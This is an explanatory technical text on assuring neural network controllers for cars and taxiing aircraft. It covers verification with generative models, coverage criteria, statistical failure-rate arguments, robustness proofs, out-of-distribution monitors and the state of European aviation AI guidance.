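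The assumption that the car ahead keeps a constant speed causes a different problem. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, and the envelope allows any gap above zero. If the car ahead then brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops, and the following car starts braking equally hard 0.1 s later, the following car travels an extra 3 m, so a gap of 1 m ends in a collision. At 10 m/s, the extra distance would be only 1 m. The safe gap therefore depends on the car's own speed, which the cruise-control network doesn't receive, so a model that accounts for braking by the car ahead requires a network with another input.

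As in fuel gauging, sensor faults remain a problem even if the motion model is perfect. If the radar loses the car ahead and reports a gap of 100 m when the true gap is 20 m, the network may give a command that is correct for 100 m.

The car can check parts of the model while driving. Under full braking at 5 m/s², its speed should fall by 0.5 m/s every 0.1 s. If it falls by only 0.3 m/s, the brakes are achieving 3 m/s², and the distance needed to brake from a closing speed of 20 m/s is 67 m instead of 40 m. But a car that discovers this at a gap of 45 m can no longer avoid the collision by braking. The car therefore has to estimate the road's grip before it needs to brake hard, or keep a gap that would be safe even with weak braking. The second option is easier to justify, but on a dry motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

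## Aircraft taxiing by camera: inputs that cannot be enumerated

The cruise-control network has two inputs, gap and closing speed, and a verifier can check every combination of them within a range. A controller that steers by camera receives an image, and nobody can specify exactly which images it may receive.

TaxiNet is a research network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from the view of a camera on the right wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a version for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz worked on Reluplex.) Software shrinks each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, the network estimates p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the heading error in degrees. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle:

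φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 m to one side and pointing straight along the runway therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

A grid over the pixel values would have too many points to check. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ images, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and almost all of them would look like random noise. The safety case needs to cover only the images that look like a runway, but no formula defines that set.

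### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network, a generator, which produces an image for a given position and heading. They trained it as part of a generative adversarial network, in which another network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generator's images from training examples. The examples were 10,000 flight simulator images covering a 200 m stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

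Cameras on two aircraft with the same position and heading error can take different images, because one aircraft may be beside a painted dash of the centreline and the other beside a gap. The generator therefore has two more inputs, called latent variables, to account for such differences. When the generator's output is connected to TaxiNet's input, the combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and its domain is a box specified by a range for each input.

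The researchers could then analyse the combined network cell by cell, as in the VerticalCAS case. They divided position and heading into 16,384 cells, found the range of steering angles that the generated images could produce in each, and worked backwards from the runway's edges.

Suppose the images for a cell with headings from 1 to 1.5 degrees can produce any steering angle from −4 to 0 degrees. At 5 m/s, the heading half a second later could be anywhere from −1 to 1.5 degrees, and the analysis has to follow every cell in that range. The analysis also lets the latent variables change freely at every step, so it includes runs in which the centreline dashes appear and disappear in any order.

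The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within the edges, which are 10 m from the centreline, provided the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for states near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. From many of those states, no controller using this steering formula could keep the aircraft on the runway. For example, an aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 20 degrees outwards crosses the edge in less than a second, even if both estimates are perfect.

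A second calculation followed all aircraft that start on the runway within 10 degrees of straight. After 16 seconds, the reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centre and stopped changing. An aircraft in that region can never leave it, so the result holds for any length of time.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) makes the analysis less pessimistic when the cells are large by analysing two time steps together instead of bounding each one separately. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the two-step method could prove safety at 3 seconds, while the older method could not. The two-step method bounds the controller's behaviour on generated images more tightly, but it does not show whether those images match the camera's.

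### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers only images that the generator can make, and these are several steps removed from the real runway. The simulator imitates the runway, and the first generator imitates the simulator. Most verifiers can't handle the types of layers in that generator, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. Each step can lose something. One attempt at the simpler generator seemed to produce only images from between the centreline dashes. A proof using it would have been formally correct but would have left out the dashes.

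The researchers also changed the domain after seeing the first results. Near the limits of the latent variables, the generator often produced images with unrealistic artefacts, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This is reasonable, since a controller shouldn't fail its safety case because of images that no camera would produce. But the cut removed 36% of the latent area, and the proof no longer covers any realistic image that the generator could make only in the removed part.

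To measure what the generator misses, Katz, Corso and colleagues took each training image and used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could make for the same position and heading. They defined recall as the fraction of training images whose closest match was within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white, or to changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of that range. The generator they chose had clearly higher recall than the one that missed the dashes.

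The recall still doesn't mean that the proof covers the training images, because a close match is a different image. The researchers also measured recall on the images the generator had learned from, and images held back from training would have been a harder test. All the images came from the same 200 m of simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

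According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there was no established way to model the wide range of real-world images mathematically, and a generator was still the leading substitute. A team using the camera outside one simulated scene therefore has to base its coverage argument on something weaker than a proof over all inputs.

### Scenario coverage

One option is to classify the conditions in which the system will operate and check that the data include them. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents software tools for this and other parts of a safety case for driving. Its example uses five categories: three kinds of weather, day or night, inner or outer lane, three kinds of curve, and a dry or wet surface. These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Six photographs from a German motorway, each showing a different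 combination, cover only 8.3% of them.

Covering every combination soon becomes impossible as the list of categories grows. Forty categories with two values each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Cheng and colleagues therefore count smaller groups of conditions, a measure they call k-projection coverage. With k = 2, the data have to include every pair of values from different categories, such as rain with night or night with a left-hand bend. The motorway example has 57 such pairs, and the six photographs cover 32 of them. The software's suggested next photograph, a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend, would add seven more.

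The measure helps engineers focus on collecting the data they are missing, whereas driving another thousand kilometres on the same sunny road may add nothing. If its categories included weather and time of day, it would quickly show how narrow the taxiing data is.

However, nine well-chosen photographs can achieve a complete score by covering all 57 pairs, yet leave 63 of the 72 combinations unseen. There are 18 combinations of weather, time of day and curve, so nine photographs must miss at least half of them. The data may include rain at night, rain on bends, and bends at night, but no rainy bends at night. Tests on these data would then miss a failure that occurs only in that combination.

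People also have to think of the categories, so if nobody lists skid marks, a dataset without any can reach 100% coverage. One photograph counts as covering a combination even if the network would fail on most other photographs of that combination.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used this measure with several other methods to extend the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks. Measured performance fell in both cases, which they count as a success because the new images revealed weaknesses that the original tests had missed. Because they combined the methods, the fall doesn't show how much scenario coverage contributed. The lower score also doesn't estimate performance in service, because the enlarged sets deliberately contain more difficult images than a vehicle would normally encounter.

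### Structural coverage

Aviation engineers already use another kind of coverage for ordinary software, which measures how much of the program the tests exercise. For the most critical functions, the aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Consider a program that acts if

(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4.

MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

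Code coverage works badly for a neural network. The program does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few images exercise nearly all of the code. What the network has learned is in its weights, so researchers have tried to define coverage in terms of the network's units instead.

Neuron coverage, the simplest version, is the fraction of units that at least one test activates. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a few training images can bring it to 100%. The small network from the collision-avoidance case shows how little this may establish:

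g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Tests at 0.5 and −0.5 together activate both units, and each gives an output of 0.5. If g(x) must never exceed 1.5, these tests miss the failure at x = 2 despite complete neuron coverage.

Sun and colleagues propose a stricter version modelled on MC/DC. They treat each unit as a decision and the units feeding it as its conditions. In their sign-sign criterion, two tests cover a pair of connected units if the first unit is the only one in its layer to switch on or off between the tests, and the second unit also switches. Related criteria also count large changes in a unit's value. An early ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 units has 300 hidden units to activate, but 12,500 connected pairs between its hidden layers.

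The case for the stricter criteria is that they make testers look for inputs they might not otherwise try. An algorithm can search for a small change to an image that switches one chosen unit. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, tests generated this way revealed undesired behaviour, including nearly identical images that received different labels.

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, argue that even these measures can't provide the confidence that MC/DC provides for ordinary software. Ashmore also helped propose the MC/DC version for networks. In ordinary software, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the program those tests reach. If every test passes but some code never runs, engineers know that either a requirement is missing, the program does something unnecessary, or the tests are incomplete.

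That reasoning needs a complete set of requirements that engineers can divide until each small piece of code has its own. It also needs a close link between the code's structure and its behaviour. Ashmore and Banks find that a neural network meets neither condition, and that even measuring the activations can be difficult on highly optimised hardware. If a test set never activates unit 37 in layer 4, engineers can't tell which requirement the tests have missed, because no requirement corresponds to that unit.

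The objection is weaker for York's fuzzy networks, because structural coverage is more useful when a network's parts have meanings. For example, if no test activates the unit that represents the rule for medium shaft speed, an engineer would know what to test next.

Ashmore and Banks still see uses for it in ordinary networks. A team could use it to compare which units the training and verification images activate, decide whether more data would help, or choose between two networks that perform equally well.

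### Statistical claims

A team can also give up on covering every input and claim only that failures are rare. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build a safety case around the probability that the network fails on a random demand. For a network that classifies images, a demand is one image, and the failure probability is

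p = Σ O(x), summed over every image x that the network gets wrong.

The operational profile assigns each image x a probability O(x) of occurring in service, so a mistake on a common image counts for more than a mistake on a rare one.

Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation from the fuel-gauging case, with these numbers, gives

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956.

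About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough, or about 47,400 if the test plan allows one failure. If a team instead retrains the network after a failure, the network is a new function and the count restarts from zero.

The tests must be independent and representative. A camera taking ten images a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they aren't independent, because each is nearly identical to the one before. The team could instead count each run as one test. A 200 m run at 5 m/s takes 40 seconds, so 30,000 runs would take 333 hours, and even these wouldn't be independent if they all used the same stretch of runway in the same light.

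What counts as a failure also changes. A wrong estimate from one image may do no harm if the next image corrects it a tenth of a second later, but an error that persists for three seconds can take the aircraft off the runway. Unlike a failure rate per image, a failure rate per run reflects this difference.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues also use the evidence that the team had before testing. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. It then finds the least favourable prior probabilities consistent with that statement. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which requires more knowledge than anyone has.

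For the target of 1 in 10,000, the least favourable case puts the good 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the target. The number of passed tests needed to reach 95% confidence then depends strongly on the starting point:

| Confidence before testing that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 32,700 |
| 75% | About 20,500 |
| 90% | About 8,300 |

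Earlier evidence can save a lot of testing, but the team has to justify the 90%. Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest drawing on the whole development process, including formal verification of robustness. It is hard to see how to turn a proof about inputs close to a few thousand images into one particular percentage. An assessor who accepts 75% instead of 90% would ask for more than twice as many tests.

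### When conditions change

The calculation assumes that neither the network nor the operational profile changes. Suppose a taxiing network fails on 1 in 100,000 demands in dry weather and 1 in 100 in rain. At an airport where rain accounts for 0.5% of demands, the overall failure rate is

0.995 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00006,

which meets the target of 1 in 10,000. At an airport where rain accounts for 20%, the rate is about 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit. The network is the same and the original tests were valid, but the claim is no longer true.

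A team could avoid this by making a separate claim for each kind of weather, but each claim would need its own 30,000 tests. The 72 combinations from the motorway example would need about 2.2 million. Scenario coverage can supply the list of conditions for these claims, but testing one photograph of each condition gives almost no evidence about the failure rate in that condition.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues call a changing operational profile a major challenge for every argument based on field testing. They also note that a new environment or an updated network can change the failure rate. The responses they cite are still research proposals, so for now the safety case has to state the conditions its failure-rate figure depends on, and the system has to detect when those conditions no longer hold.

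### Small changes to an image

The continuity problem also arises here, where the network has far more inputs. A network can give very different outputs for two images that look the same to a person. A classifier would give them different labels, and TaxiNet would estimate different positions, which would change the steering angle.

The number of inputs is a large part of the trouble. Suppose each of the 128 pixels can move the estimated position by 0.5 m as it goes from black to white. If every pixel changes by only 1% of that range, each in the worst direction, the estimate moves by

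128 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.64 m.

When the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 6 cm. Testing with random noise can therefore make a network look far steadier than it is. Katz, Corso and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found sequences of small disturbances that could steer the aircraft off the runway.

Cheng and colleagues include a test for this problem in their software. The test applies several known disturbances to a set of images and records how far the network's confidence in the right answer falls. For a sign marking the end of a no-overtaking zone, added noise cut the confidence from 100% to 16.6%. Over the whole set, the network performed well under haze and fog but badly under snow and under changes computed to mislead it.

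Formal verification can go further by proving local robustness around a chosen image x₀. For a network f that estimates a position, the property is

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2 m, the proof would cover every combination of 1% changes, including the worst one, and the network in the example above would fail.

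The proof doesn't show that f(x₀) is right, because the network's position estimate can be 4 m off and still stay constant near x₀. The proof also covers only images close to x₀. When the aircraft moves sideways, a painted line may shift by one pixel, which changes some pixels by much more than 1%. A shadow or a skid mark does the same. TaxiNet's software adjusts each image to the same average brightness, which removes a uniform brightening but not a shadow across half the runway.

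Ten thousand local proofs therefore cover the inputs close to 10,000 images, with gaps between them. Zhao, Banks and colleagues accept such proofs as evidence for low-level claims but say that the proofs alone can't justify a safety claim for the whole system.

The generator method instead covers large, meaningful differences between images, such as the movement of a centreline dash, but not camera noise. A continuity bound could extend its results to real images. If every real image lies within a distance r of a generated image for the same position and heading, and the steering angle has Lipschitz constant L, the two images produce steering angles that differ by at most L · r. With L = 4 degrees per unit of distance and r = 0.5, that is 2 degrees. The team could widen the steering range in every cell by 2 degrees at each end and repeat the analysis of the aircraft's motion.

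This is Zakrzewski's bound between test points, with generated images instead of the grid, but here nobody can prove a value for r. The recall measurements give the distance only for images the team already has, and an image with a new kind of marking may be much further from the generated images.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Whichever method the team uses, it won't cover every image. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, that any guarantee on new data requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. Engineers call an input that doesn't fit "out of distribution".

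Cheng and colleagues provide a monitor that records, during training, which of a chosen group of the network's units are on and which are off for each image. In operation, it raises a warning if the current pattern is too far from every recorded one. The warning means that no similar activity occurred in training, but the network's answer may still be correct.

Someone has to choose how far a pattern may differ from those seen in training before the monitor warns. Twenty units have about a million possible on-off patterns, and 10,000 training images can produce at most 10,000 of them, less than 1%. A monitor that accepts only exact matches may reject many ordinary images. If it also accepts patterns that differ in one unit, it can accept up to 210,000, or about 20%. If it allows two differences, it could in principle accept every pattern and never warn.

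False alarms matter more than they would in a single test because the system checks ten images a second. At that rate, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 alarms an hour. The system could wait for three suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm, but the aircraft would travel another metre or more in that time.

Missed detections are harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues don't report a detection rate for their monitor. If a team tested a monitor on 299 independent images of snow and it flagged them all, the team could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such images. But a measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar images that the team thought to collect, so this test would provide little evidence about hail, smoke or a runway with new markings.

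Some faults also produce familiar images. A frozen camera keeps sending an ordinary picture of the runway, which the monitor accepts. The aircraft may drift towards the edge while the network repeats its last good estimate. A simple conventional check that the picture changes as the aircraft moves would catch this. Sahu and Carlan suggest using images that pass the monitor but cause the network to fail as a measure of the remaining risk.

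The system must also do something safe after a warning. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s that slows by 1 m/s every second stops within 12.5 m, a shorter distance than a car on a motorway would need, but an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another one landing. The fallback therefore needs its own safety argument. It might use a pilot who takes over or a position sensor that doesn't rely on the camera.

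### European aviation guidance in 2026

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that aviation's existing software standards are not enough for systems whose behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements. EASA is developing a framework that adds "learning assurance".

Cima and colleagues describe the development process behind this framework. It requires an independent check that the data are complete and representative with respect to the requirements, and that the team used them correctly throughout. The team must also examine how well the network generalizes to new inputs and where it fails. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* provides a grid for selecting methods to check completeness and representativeness and to handle corner cases.

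The process addresses stability partly when the network is moved to the aircraft's computer. Engineers often simplify a network so that it runs fast enough on flight hardware, and rounding can then change its outputs. Cima and colleagues require the team to verify that performance guarantees still hold after this step. For TaxiNet, a proof about the original network might not apply to the version on board. Their outline of the process sets no limit on how quickly an output may change, so the team would have to set one in the requirements at the start.

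EASA's formal rules are still in preparation. The first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 in EASA's list of proposed amendments. It contains EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that responses to those comments were still pending. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, gave 2026 as its expected date, but it had not been published at the time of AVweb's report.

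Which EASA guidance applies depends partly on how much a human is involved. The earlier guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft that adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A camera system that suggests a steering angle to the pilot could fall under the earlier guidance, but one that taxis an empty aircraft would need the new material. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, the method used for the cruise-control networks.

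Industry is writing a separate standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The working group's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who developed the fuel-gauging method. The group plans to publish supporting information, example uses and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by mid-2027.
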